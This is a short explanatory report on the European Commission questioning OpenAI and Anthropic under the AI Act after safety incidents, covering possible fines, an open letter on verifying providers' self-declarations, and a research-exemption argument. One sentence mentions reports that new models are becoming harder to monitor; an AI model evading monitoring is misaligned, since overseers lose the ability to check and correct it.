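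The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. After safety incidents at both companies, it asked how many had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the Commission finds that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, *Article 101* (European Commission) allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

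Uuk also reports an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to use all these powers if necessary. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers consider the incidents exempt because they happened during research and testing. The Commission has not yet taken a decision that would let a court rule on that argument.
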